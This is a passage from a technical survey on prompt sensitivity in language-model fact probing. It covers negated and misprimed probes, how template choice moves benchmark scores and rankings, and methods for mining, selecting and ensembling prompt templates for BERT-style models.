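The answers so far have changed too easily, but negation often changes them too little. Ettinger used the 18 nouns from the hypernym test and compared the probabilities of one true and one false ending for each sentence. "Bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a", and less probable after "A robin is not a". Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the positive sentences and in none of the negative ones. BERT-large's top words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

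This does not prove that BERT ignores "not". People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, because nobody would think it was one. A model that interpreted the sentence correctly could still give "tree" a low probability, since its task is to predict what people write. Ettinger therefore also used sentences from a later experiment in which some negations are natural, such as "quitting isn't very easy", and others are not, such as "vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". The table shows the percentage of sentences for which BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

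| Model | Natural, positive | Natural, negative | Less natural, positive | Less natural, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 75.0 | 100 | 75.0 | 0 |

With natural sentences, BERT did at least as well on the negative versions as on the positive ones. Each percentage comes from only eight sentences, but the difference between 100% and zero is large. Ettinger thinks this is probably because statements like the natural ones are more frequent in the training text.

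*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* covers far more sentences. Kassner and Schütze negated LAMA's templates and questions by hand, producing 42,867 prompts, and compared the predictions with those for the originals. The table shows how often the most probable word stayed the same. The last column compares BERT-large's whole ranking before and after negation, where 100 means an identical order.

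| Facts | BERT-base, same top word (%) | BERT-large, same top word (%) | BERT-large, rank correlation (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 11.2 | 20.1 | 88.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 35.7 | 22.7 | 47.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 52.1 | 45.0 | 84.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 58.8 | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 34.9 | 31.3 | 88.6 |
| Quiz-like questions | 42.9 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

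After "Birds cannot", BERT-large still ranked "fly" first, with a slightly higher probability than after "Birds can". Some of its other answers were sensible, such as Ferrari, Fiat and BMW for companies that do not own Lexus. After "The capital of X is not", its top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are more natural continuations than another city's name. BERT also handled negation better than the older model ELMo, one version of which kept the same top word for 89.4% of the many-to-one facts when the prompt was negated.

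Kassner and Schütze tested whether rank correlations are high for any two similar sentences, since two sentences about birthplaces will both favour cities. They changed the subject instead of adding a negation, as in "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". The correlations were generally lower than for negation, so replacing the name changed the ranking more than reversing the meaning did. The exceptions were dates of birth and one-to-one facts.

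BERT-large gave the same answer to both prompts in 61% of ParaRel's paraphrase pairs, though it should almost always do so. It also kept its answer for 45% of the negated many-to-one prompts, where negation should almost always change it. The two tests use different templates and candidate sets, so the exact gap means little, but paraphrase and negation clearly affect BERT much more similarly than they should.

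Kassner and Schütze suspect that negation is hard to learn because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. They tested this by training a new BERT-base model on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, and subjects in the same group shared the same properties. For 70% of the subjects, the training data included both kinds of sentence. For the rest, it included only one kind, and the model had to infer the other, for example "x is not bad" from "x is good".

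The model was right on 90% of the sentences it had seen but on only 20% of the new ones, so making negation common was not enough. However, it did just as badly on new positive sentences as on new negative ones, so it had trouble with the inference in general rather than with negation specifically. After further training on labelled examples, it classified all the new sentences correctly as true or false. BERT can therefore represent the distinction, though judging a complete sentence is easier than supplying a missing word.

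### How one extra word can mislead

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong answer in front of the prompt, followed by a question mark, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". They used only prompts that BERT-large had originally answered correctly. The misleading word was one of the following:

- a random word ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]")
- the right answer for another subject ("Somalia?")
- a wrong answer that BERT-large had already ranked highly ("Prussia?")
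- the same highly ranked word, with 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between it and the prompt

The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that BERT-large lost.

| Facts | Number | Random word | Answer for another subject | Highly ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
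| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

BERT-large started with a perfect score on these prompts, so any disturbance could only lower it. The drop caused by random words measures the effect of an unusual opening alone. Plausible wrong answers lowered the score much more, which shows that the content of the added word matters too. When that word was a highly ranked wrong answer, the model got almost no birthplaces right. One-to-one facts, such as capitals, were the most resistant, as they were to changes in sentence structure.

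The highly ranked words are a severe test, because they promote an answer that was already near the top. The format is also odd. In ordinary text, a word just mentioned often comes up again, so "Kiev?" is a reasonable hint that the next sentence is about Kiev, but it would not change a person's belief about where someone was born.

In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) avoided the odd format and removed the need to recall obscure facts. They stated an invented fact and then asked about it: "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is [MASK]". They chose items like this one, on which all the tested models preferred "Paris" to the other capitals, and then added irrelevant information, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia". The full test has 40,928 items about countries, jobs, monuments and sports.

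A single distraction of the same kind as the key fact or its answer made BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 substantially less accurate. RoBERTa-large was the most resistant, but its accuracy also dropped. Further distractions reduced accuracy only a little more, and a couple of models even improved, perhaps because the extra names formed a list. Unrelated additions, such as a statement that Rowan drives a car, left accuracy very high, though they gradually lowered the probability of the right answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models also fail when their input contains distracting material.

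### Could surface associations explain both failures?

BERT may choose words mainly because its training text associates them with the words in the prompt, which would explain why its answers sometimes change too easily and sometimes too little. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but replaces some of those words, so the associations shift and the answer can change. Adding "not" to a prompt about a robin reverses the meaning but leaves the word "robin" in place, so "bird" remains the top answer. A misleading word in the prompt adds another strong association.

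Kassner and Schütze propose a version of this in which BERT matches the prompt to similar sentences in its training text or to recent context. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics* summarises two related proposals from other researchers. One is that models do well on facts that are easy to guess from a name. The other is that they pick the candidate of the right type that is most similar to the subject, much as a comparison of fixed word vectors would.

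The presence of related words cannot fully explain BERT's answers, because word order also matters. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence in the test with Pablo's lumber, BERT-large's P@1 fell from 35.3% to 17.4%, even though the words were the same. The items BERT still got right often contained a strong clue, such as "checkmate" for chess, which suggests that it uses simple associations too. In another test, BERT-large gave "served" a higher probability after "which customer the waitress had" than after "which waitress the customer had". It preferred the right order in 86.4% of such cases, but the probabilities differed by more than 0.01 in only 43.2% of all cases.

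Related words do not always raise each other's probability. Misra and colleagues found that BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 in "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast" when "meteorite" came before the sentence. When "pork" came before it instead, "bacon" was not among the top five words, so its probability was at most 0.03. Such reversals were common in sentences that already pointed strongly to one word. The effect of changing "plays in" to "plays at" is also hard to explain by the topics of the words, because neither preposition has much to do with any particular position on a team.

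A broader version of the explanation that includes associations with whole phrases and word order can fit these results, but it might also fit any other result. To be testable, it needs a measure of association, taken from the training text, that predicts in advance which paraphrases will change the answer.

A model that kept its answer across paraphrases, even when the measured associations favoured different words, would count clearly against this explanation. So would a model that picked out Sebastian's country however many other countries the text mentioned, which the models in Pandia and Ettinger's test could not reliably do. Negation could also provide evidence against it, but the existing test sentences do not separate the possibilities well. BERT's success on natural negations could come from some grasp of "not" or from having seen similar statements. Its failure on unnatural ones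 could come from ignoring "not" or from correctly predicting that nobody would write them. A better test would use negated sentences that people have good reason to write but that have no close match in the training text.

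## What prompt sensitivity does to benchmark scores and rankings

Some researchers treat a fill-in-the-blank score as a lower bound on what a model knows, as Petroni and colleagues did with LAMA. Others use it to rank models or to decide whether a model has a concept, such as "bird". How much prompt sensitivity undermines each of these conclusions depends on how far scores and rankings move when only the wording changes.

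Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, measured this directly. This group is different from the Cao and colleagues who gave the same prompts to models and people. They used 32 LAMA relations, excluding those where a subject can have several objects. For each relation they collected at least five templates from earlier work, removed any with the wrong meaning, and fixed the list before running any model. They put the blank last in every template so that they could test GPT-2 too. Their fourth model, BART, was trained to restore damaged text.

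### How far scores move

The table shows P@1 in percent, averaged over relations. The "worst" and "best" columns use the lowest- and highest-scoring template for each relation. The last column shows the standard deviation across each relation's templates, averaged over relations.

| Model | LAMA template | Worst template | Best template | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.1 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 8.75 |
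| RoBERTa-large | 32.3 | 15.6 | 41.4 | 9.07 |
| BART-large | 27.7 | 16.2 | 38.9 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.2 | 11.2 | 33.5 | 8.56 |

BERT-large scores twice as high with the best templates as with the worst. On more than 70% of relations, the gap between the best and worst templates is over ten points, which is larger than most gaps between models.

The most striking variation was for the relation between people and the languages they speak, where BERT-large's P@1 ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the template, and BART-large's from 0.2% to 71.9%. Some of this variation may come from templates that favour a common answer such as "French", whoever the prompt is about.

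### How far rankings move

The ranking of the four models changed with the template on 31 of the 32 relations. For the relation between a thing and its owner, three different models ranked first and three ranked last across four templates.

The 96.9% figure includes any change in ranking, however small. With four models and at least five templates, two models with similar scores are enough to make a relation count as unstable. Rankings based on the averages in the table are much steadier. BERT-large comes first and GPT-2 XL last in all three score columns. Only RoBERTa-large and BART-large change places, in the "worst" column, where they are 0.6 points apart.

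Measuring how much the order changes would be more informative. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this for six generative models after making small edits to multiple-choice and other benchmark questions. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. The paper also reports the rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change and swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average was 0.87 to 0.91 for edits such as splitting words, but 0.63 to 0.67 for adding quotation marks or line breaks. Some edits therefore mostly swap close competitors, while others change the order much more.

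A single template can also hide a difference between models. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) compared BERT-large with a version trained to predict whole words. Both models scored 24.5% on the LAMA facts that are not easy to guess from names, with one template per relation. Zhao and colleagues then wrote five templates for each relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and added alternative names for the subjects. Averaged over these prompts, the whole-word version scored 13.6% and BERT-large scored 11.0%.

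Both averages are low, partly because the new templates vary widely in quality. Some only imply the relation, such as "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]" for a place of death. The whole-word version may simply handle unusual wording better, which is useful but doesn't mean it has learned more facts.

### Other names for the same thing

A model's answer can change with the name used for the subject, as well as with the template. For "The capital of the U.S. is [MASK]", BERT-large answered "Washington", but when Cao and colleagues replaced "the U.S." with "America", it answered "Chicago". It answered "Beijing" for "China" but "Bangkok" for "Cathay". For Einstein's birthplace, it answered "Berlin" when the prompt used only his surname and "Vienna" when it used his full name. Both are wrong (he was born in Ulm), so this change would not affect accuracy.

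Cao and colleagues took up to five names for each subject from Wikidata. On average, each of the four models gave the same answer under every name for fewer than 40% of the facts. This test is strict, since a model fails on a fact if just one name that is rare in modern texts, such as "Cathay" for China, changes its answer. The names are also not always equivalent, since "America" can mean a continent.

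The choice of the subject's name matters less than the choice of template. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, BERT-large gave the same answer to 55% of prompt pairs that differed only in the name, but to only 15% of pairs that differed only in the template. Its accuracy ranged from 7% to 16% across sets of names, and from almost zero to 37% across sets of templates.

### Training text that overlaps the test

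LAMA's facts come largely from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia is a large part of BERT's training text but not of GPT-2's. To see how much this matters, Cao and colleagues trained both models further on mixtures of general web text and the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts. Each mixture had 99,000 sentences. The table shows P@1 on LAMA in percent.

| Share of LAMA passages in the extra text | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 base | GPT-2 medium |
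|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.1 | 39.1 | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| 0% | 30.5 | 33.1 | 15.2 | 22.1 |
| 20% | 35.8 | 39.6 | 22.0 | 28.2 |
| 100% | 40.2 | 42.5 | 26.8 | 33.1 |

The gap between BERT-large and GPT-2 medium shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4 when both had extra training on the LAMA passages. Extra training on web text alone produced most of that reduction, because it lowered BERT-large's score by six points and barely changed GPT-2 medium's. GPT-2 medium with all the LAMA passages in its extra training scored the same as BERT-large without any.

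This is an extreme form of overlap, because the passages state many of the facts in the test. But 99,000 sentences are very few compared with the original training text, so the models' training data still differs. The remaining nine points could come from BERT's design or from the Wikipedia articles in its original training data.

Whether the overlap is a problem depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher comparing BERT's design with GPT-2's has reason to discount what a model learned from Wikipedia, but someone choosing a model to supply facts does not. Cao and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether a test should assess the design, the training text or both.

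### The causal diagram

Cao and colleagues explain these effects with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher wants to measure the effect of the model on the score. But the way people ordinarily write influences both the text a model learns from and the templates that researchers think of. This creates a second connection between model and score:

model ← training text ← ordinary usage → template → score

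Suppose two models have read the same birthplaces, one mostly in sentences like "X was born in Y" and the other mostly in sentences like "X, a native of Y". A template with "was born in" will favour the first model, although both have had the same chance to learn the facts. Statisticians call this link through wording a back-door path. Similar paths run through the names of the subjects and, when the training text and the test both draw on Wikipedia, through the choice of facts.

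The diagram describes the problem slightly too broadly. In most of these tests every model gets the same template, which already blocks the path through the template. But one template suits some models better than others, so the result holds only for that template. Averaging over many templates is a sensible response to either problem.

### Averaging over templates and names

The adjustment by Cao and colleagues is an average of this kind:

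P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here E is the result, m the model, r the relation, p a template, and x the test items written with a particular choice of names. The notation do(M = m) means that the researcher sets the model and leaves everything else unchanged. To apply the formula, the researcher scores the model with each combination of template and names, multiplies each score by the weight P(p, x), and adds the products.

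Cao and colleagues couldn't test every possible template and name, so they sampled some of each and weighted them equally. They state that equal weighting is an assumption, and it can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A scores 20% with a common phrasing and 60% with a rare one, while model B scores 35% with both. With equal weights, A averages 40% and ranks above B. If the common phrasing gets 90% of the weight, as it might in ordinary use, A's average falls to 24% and B ranks higher.

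To test whether averaging makes rankings more stable, Cao and colleagues drew 20 relations at random, ranked eight models on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They ran this test separately with LAMA's own templates and names, with templates and names chosen at random for each run, and with the adjustment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took its most common rank, and the percentage in which the most common order of all eight models appeared.

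| Model | LAMA wording | Random wording | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 100.0 | 78.1 | 100.0 |
| BART-large | 97.7 | 61.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 63.5 | 40.7 | 98.2 |
| BART-base | 63.4 | 61.6 | 98.2 |
| BERT-base | 56.4 | 45.4 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.7 | 44.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 74.2 | 35.7 | 77.8 |
| Order of all eight | 25.5 | 5.5 | 68.5 |

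Even with LAMA's wording fixed, the most frequent ranking of the models appeared in only a quarter of the runs, so the choice of relations alone can change a ranking. That share fell to 5.5% with random wording and rose to 68.5% with averaging. The matching figures in the last column suggest that most of the remaining changes are swaps between two models with close scores, such as BERT-base and RoBERTa-large.

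The improvement is large, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. An alphabetical ranking of the models, for example, would score 100% on this test. The runs also overlap, since two random draws of 20 relations from 32 share 12.5 on average, and new relations would probably change the order more often. Averaging over wording also doesn't change a model's training data, so any advantage BERT has from Wikipedia remains in the adjusted ranking.

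Templates as a group may also favour some models. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) compares templates with prompts that are mostly unique to each fact. The two methods rank models differently, except for the top domain-specific models. Models are also more likely to give similar answers for different subjects when probed with templates. Averaging over more templates would not reveal either difference.

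### Why an average is steadier than one relation

A standard deviation of 8.75 points suggests that a benchmark score is nearly worthless, but that figure is for a single relation. A benchmark averages many relations, and a template that happens to be bad for one may be offset by a good one for another. If a researcher picks one template at random for each of n relations, and the effects are independent, the standard deviation of the average is

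σ / √n = 8.75 / √32 ≈ 1.5 points

The same reasoning applies to the range from 23.5% to 46.7%. To get the lowest score by chance, a researcher would have to pick the worst template for all 32 relations.

The effects may not be independent, however. If one person writes all the templates in a style that suits a model badly, the scores for many relations will fall together. With a correlation ρ between the effects on any two relations, the standard deviation becomes

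σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

A correlation of only 0.2 would raise it from 1.5 points to about 4.2, more than the difference between BART-large and GPT-2 XL with LAMA's templates.

As a rough check on the estimate of 1.5 points, Zhao and colleagues selected prompts at random 50,000 times and calculated overall accuracy each time. BERT-large's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is the same order of magnitude, although Zhao and colleagues' templates are more varied and cover 41 relations. The standard deviation is still a fifth of BERT-large's average score of 11.0%, and the highest and lowest scores were almost 16 points apart.

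Averaging reduces only the effects of choices that vary within the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the effect of random variation between items and between prompts shrinks as researchers add more of each, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, does not. Testing a thousand templates by P@1 with an open candidate set would still not show what the score would be with a restricted set.

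### Separating wording from difficulty

An average also hides which questions cause the errors. A model that is right 80% of the time may always fail on the same fifth of the questions, or it may fail on some wordings of every question. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) shows how to distinguish these cases by testing several paraphrases of each question.

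They score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let θ be the share of a question's paraphrases that the model gets right. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ between questions

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the variance attributable to paraphrasing. It is zero if, for each question, the model gets every paraphrase right or every paraphrase wrong. The variance of θ between questions reflects differences that persist across paraphrases, such as difficulty. The next table applies the formula to ten invented questions with five paraphrases each. Accuracy is 80% in every row, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

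| Pattern of answers | From paraphrasing | Between questions | Share from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions always right, two always wrong | 0 | 0.160 | 0% |
| Every question right on four of five paraphrases | 0.160 | 0 | 100% |
| Six always right, two right on four of five, two right on one of five | 0.064 | 0.096 | 40% |

Srikanth and colleagues also define paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model gets two paraphrases both right or both wrong. It equals 1 minus twice the variance from paraphrasing, so it is 87% in the last row. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as does the divergence that Jiang and colleagues measure, but ParaRel's consistency does not.

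To apply the method, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Some problems ask a model to choose the better explanation for two events, and others ask it to decide whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. On the problems based on image captions, RoBERTa-large was right 84.6% of the time and had a paraphrastic consistency of 90.1%. By the formula above, paraphrasing accounts for about 38% of its variance. For DeBERTa, a later model that scored 80.5% with a consistency of 84.1%, the share is about 51%.

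DeBERTa was more accurate than RoBERTa on the original test sets for all four groups of problems, but less accurate on the paraphrases for three of them. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because Srikanth and colleagues selected the problems partly by RoBERTa's confidence and then corrected the scores for this.

Paraphrastic consistency needs to be read together with accuracy. On the problems about explanations, a simple model that looks only at which words and short phrases occur was perfectly consistent but only 52.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. Measured consistency also depends on whether people or machines write the paraphrases. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones for three of the four groups, probably because the machine-written sentences differed less from the originals.

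The published ParaRel results limit how large this share can be for BERT-large. The model was right with every template on 29.5% of the facts and with no template on 34.3%. Paraphrasing can contribute variance only through the other 36.2%, and θ(1 − θ) is never more than 0.25, so it contributes at most 0.09. At that maximum, the total variance is about 0.25, so the share from paraphrasing is at most about 36%. Most of the variation in BERT-large's correctness on ParaRel is therefore between facts, at least with the restricted candidate sets.

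Romanou and colleagues apply the same split to current benchmarks. Changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models they tested. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate that effect from randomness in the answers. Many of their changes are typing errors or stray characters rather than paraphrases.

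### Which conclusions survive

Prompt sensitivity alone does not undermine the claim that a score is a lower bound on what a model knows. If a model knows a fact and retrieves it with "x died in y", a failure with another template does not show that the model lacks the fact. This is why Jiang and colleagues could describe their search for better templates as tightening the bound.

Zhao and colleagues report that BERT-large's accuracy rose from 11.0% on average to 44.5% with the best prompt for each relation, and to 65.6% when a fact counted as known if any of its prompts worked. They use the last figure to approximate the limit of what the model contains. But each additional prompt gives the model another chance to guess correctly, and with an average of 263 prompts for each pair of subject and relation, some of these successes are probably lucky.

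To treat a score as a lower bound on what a model knows, researchers therefore need to allow for guessing and choose the template on facts outside the test set. As a rough illustration, suppose BERT-base knows a share k of LAMA's facts and answers the rest with the relation's most common object, which is right 22.0% of the time. Its score would be k + (1 − k) × 0.22, so its actual score of 31.1% would mean that it knows about 12% of the facts. BERT's guesses are not this simple, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

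Rankings are reliable when they are based on many relations and templates and the gap between the models is clearly larger than the variation from wording. BERT-large's lead over GPT-2 XL on LAMA meets both conditions. A ranking based on one relation and one template does not, and neither does a lead of a point or two on the whole benchmark. Even a reliable ranking applies to the models as trained, and is little evidence of whether one design learns facts better than another.

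Prompt sensitivity most weakens the claim that a model has a concept. To support that claim, the model must give the right answer for the same word under any clear wording, and averaging hides the cases where it doesn't. For example, when the test set grew from 18 nouns to 576, BERT named the right category in both singular and plural for only 36.6% of the nouns. Even success under every wording would not prove that BERT has the concept because, as Petroni and colleagues point out, it may only have learned which words occur together. A useful test of whether BERT has the concept of a bird would report how many wordings BERT gets right for each kind of bird and compare the results with those of simple word vectors on the same nouns.

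## Writing, choosing and combining prompts

Some remedies for prompt sensitivity change only the text the model receives. Researchers can write more templates, pick the best one, combine the predictions from several, or add a word to clarify the question. The prompts stay readable, so anyone can check whether the question is still the same.

### Collecting templates

Jiang and colleagues collected new templates for LAMA's 41 T-REx relations in two ways. First, they mined Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, such as Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, assuming that many of these sentences state the relation. Keeping the words between the two names turns "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" into "x was born in y".

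This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where the key word comes before both names. For such sentences, Jiang and colleagues used a parser to find the shortest chain of grammatical links between the names and kept everything from the chain's leftmost word to its rightmost, which here gives "capital of x is y". They dropped templates that were longer than ten words or had only function words and punctuation, and kept the 40 most frequent ones for each relation.

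However, a frequent phrase may not express the relation. Zhao and colleagues point out that the templates mined for where someone worked include "[X] to meet [Y]".

The other way was to paraphrase existing templates by back-translation. A translation program turned each template into seven German versions, and each of those into seven English ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 49 results by

P(German version | original) × P(paraphrase | German version)

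and kept the highest. The product is large when both translation steps are likely, which favours paraphrases close to the original meaning. From "x shares a border with y", for example, back-translation can produce "x has a common border with y" and "x adjoins y".

### Picking the best template

To pick a template t, Jiang and colleagues measured its accuracy on training facts:

A(t) = (number of training facts for which t gives the gold answer) / (number of training facts)

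The training facts also came from Wikidata and did not overlap with LAMA. There were about 950 per relation on average. The table shows BERT-base's resulting P@1 on T-REx, in percent. LAMA's handwritten template scored 31.1%.

| Templates available | Best one | Best three, averaged | Best five, averaged | Learned weights | Any template may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 31.4 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
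| Mined and handwritten | 31.6 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 52.6 |
| Paraphrases of the best mined one | 32.7 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 48.1 |
| Paraphrases of the handwritten one | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 47.9 |

The best single template came from paraphrasing the handwritten one and gained three points. But the handwritten and chosen templates both scored 22.8% when averaged over distinct answers, so the gain seems to come from facts with common answers. Using separate training facts does not prevent this if the same answers are common in both sets. BERT-large did improve on this stricter average, from 25.7% to 28.1%, with the best mined or handwritten template.

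Picking a template this way also takes many labelled facts. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used only five per relation to choose among LAMA's templates and those of Jiang and colleagues. They put four of the facts in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the answer for the fifth, and repeated this for each fact. Across nine generative models, the chosen templates scored five to seven points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average template and the best. For most of the models, the chosen template beat the average one only about 56% of the time.

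Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, propose a way to choose without any labelled answers. They pick the template with the highest mutual information between inputs and predictions, estimated as

I = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty. A template that gives "French" for everyone scores zero, and so does one that leaves the model equally unsure about everyone. A high score requires confident answers that differ between people.

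With 20 templates for each of eight datasets, this method got 90% of the way from the average template's accuracy to the best one's on the largest version of GPT-3. It was less reliable on smaller models, and Sorensen and colleagues did not test masked language models. The measure does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. If a template made a model swap "French" and "Dutch" for every person, the template's score would stay the same.

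### Averaging predictions: the DirectX example

Instead of relying on one template, Jiang and colleagues also combined several into a prompt ensemble. They took the K templates with the highest training accuracy and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities:

s(y) = (1/K) × Σᵢ log P(y | x, tᵢ)

The candidate y with the highest s is the answer. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities without changing their order.

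The example uses prompts about DirectX, a set of Microsoft programming tools. The table gives BERT's log probabilities for the two main candidates, and values closer to zero mean a more probable word. "Intel" is not among the five most probable words for the mined template, so its log probability there must be below −3.19, the value for the fifth word. The averages are calculated from the other columns.

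| Prompt | Intel | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by [MASK] (handwritten) | −1.06 | −2.21 |
| DirectX is created by [MASK] (paraphrased) | −2.30 | −2.23 |
| [MASK] released the DirectX (mined) | below −3.19 | −1.77 |
| Average of handwritten and paraphrased | −1.68 | −2.22 |
| Average of all three | below −2.18 | −2.07 |

The model slightly prefers "Microsoft" with the paraphrase but strongly prefers "Intel" with the handwritten prompt, so averaging the two still gives "Intel". The average becomes correct only when it includes the mined template. That template also changes the question slightly, since a company can release a product that another company developed.

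The result depends on averaging logarithms. If we average the probabilities instead, "Intel" gets at least 14.9% and "Microsoft" 12.9%, so the ensemble is still wrong. A logarithm becomes very negative as a probability approaches zero, so one template that gives a word a very low probability can nearly rule it out. Jiang and colleagues found that averaging logarithms worked better for their mined templates, and suggest this as the reason.

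The same property can do harm when a template excludes the right answer for grammatical reasons. For example, a single template with "a" before the blank could remove "animal" from the ensemble's answers. Averaging plain probabilities, as Hanna and Mareček do, avoids this problem.

### Learning how much each template counts

A plain average gives a poor template as much influence as a good one. Jiang and colleagues therefore also learned a weight for each template:

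s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ × log P(y | x, tᵢ)

The weights for a relation are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts them to maximize the probability of the gold answers to the training facts, while BERT stays fixed. In the DirectX example with just the handwritten prompt and its paraphrase, "Microsoft" would rank first only if the paraphrase had more than 94% of the weight.

Learned weights raised BERT-base to 39.6%, its best result with prompt weights learned for that model. They helped mined templates more than paraphrases, probably because mined templates vary more in wording and quality. When each distinct answer counts equally, the score rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the 8.5-point overall gain. On facts that are hard to guess from names, it rose from 21.3% to 29.4%. On the three relations in Google-RE, it barely changed, from 9.8% to 10.4%.

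The weights usually concentrate on one template. For ownership, "x is owned by y" has a weight of 0.485, and "x was acquired by y" and "x division of y" have 0.151 each. For religion, "x who converted to y" has 0.615, followed by "y tirthankara x" with 0.190. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so this second template suggests Jainism before anyone fills in a name. A reader can spot such a clue in the templates but not from the accuracy score alone.

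Weights learned on one model often work on another. BERT-base scored 40.1% with weights from BERT-large, slightly more than with its own. BERT-large fell from 43.9% to 42.2% with weights from BERT-base. The loss was larger for ERNIE, a model with added information about named entities, which fell from 43.8% to 40.5% with BERT-base's weights.

Tuning prompts on one model and then using them to test another gives the first model an advantage. ERNIE leads BERT-base by 4.2 points when each model uses its own prompt weights, but by only 0.9 points when both use BERT-base's.

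### Why 52.6% is not an achievable score

The last column of the template selection table counts a fact as correct if any available template retrieves it. To get 52.6% in practice, a user would need to know which template to trust for each fact, but the calculation uses the gold answer to make that choice.

Some of these successes are also lucky guesses. Suppose a relation has five possible answers, and each of five templates always produces the same answer, different from the other four. For every fact, one of the templates will be right, so the score is 100% even though the predictions don't depend on the subject. A better way of combining templates might score above 39.6%, but it could not recover successes of this kind.

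In another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, this figure rose while the usable score fell. They edited their templates by masking one word at a time and replacing it with the word to which BERT assigned the highest probability, given the training facts. The share of facts that at least one template retrieved rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the score with learned weights fell from 38.1% to 37.5%, and the score of the best single template fell from 31.9% to 30.2%.

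### Letting BERT supply its own anchors

Hanna and Mareček mostly took their anchors, the extra category members in a prompt, from the list of gold answers. *Seeking Clozure* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2023) uses anchors from BERT-large itself.

To find anchors for "dogs", they use eleven phrases in which writers list things of the same kind, such as "such as dogs and [MASK]" and "especially dogs or [MASK]". They take BERT's ten most probable words for each phrase. The score of a word z is its average probability over the phrases that produced it:

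s(z) = (1/n) × Σᵢ P(z | phrase i), where n is the number of phrases with z in the top ten

Liu and colleagues use the five best words as anchors. They fill in one copy of each template per anchor, for example "[MASK] such as dogs and cats", and average the log probabilities over all copies and templates. In their illustration, BERT completes "A kea is a [MASK]" with "fish". The kea is a New Zealand parrot, and with "parrots" as an anchor, BERT predicts "birds".

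Many anchors are poor. On the 576 nouns that Ravichander and colleagues collected, the top anchor shared a nearby WordNet category with the target word only 28.6% of the time. One of the anchors for "car" is "yes". The formula may be partly responsible. It divides by the number of phrases that produced the word, so a word that scores high with one phrase can rank above a word that scores lower with all eleven.

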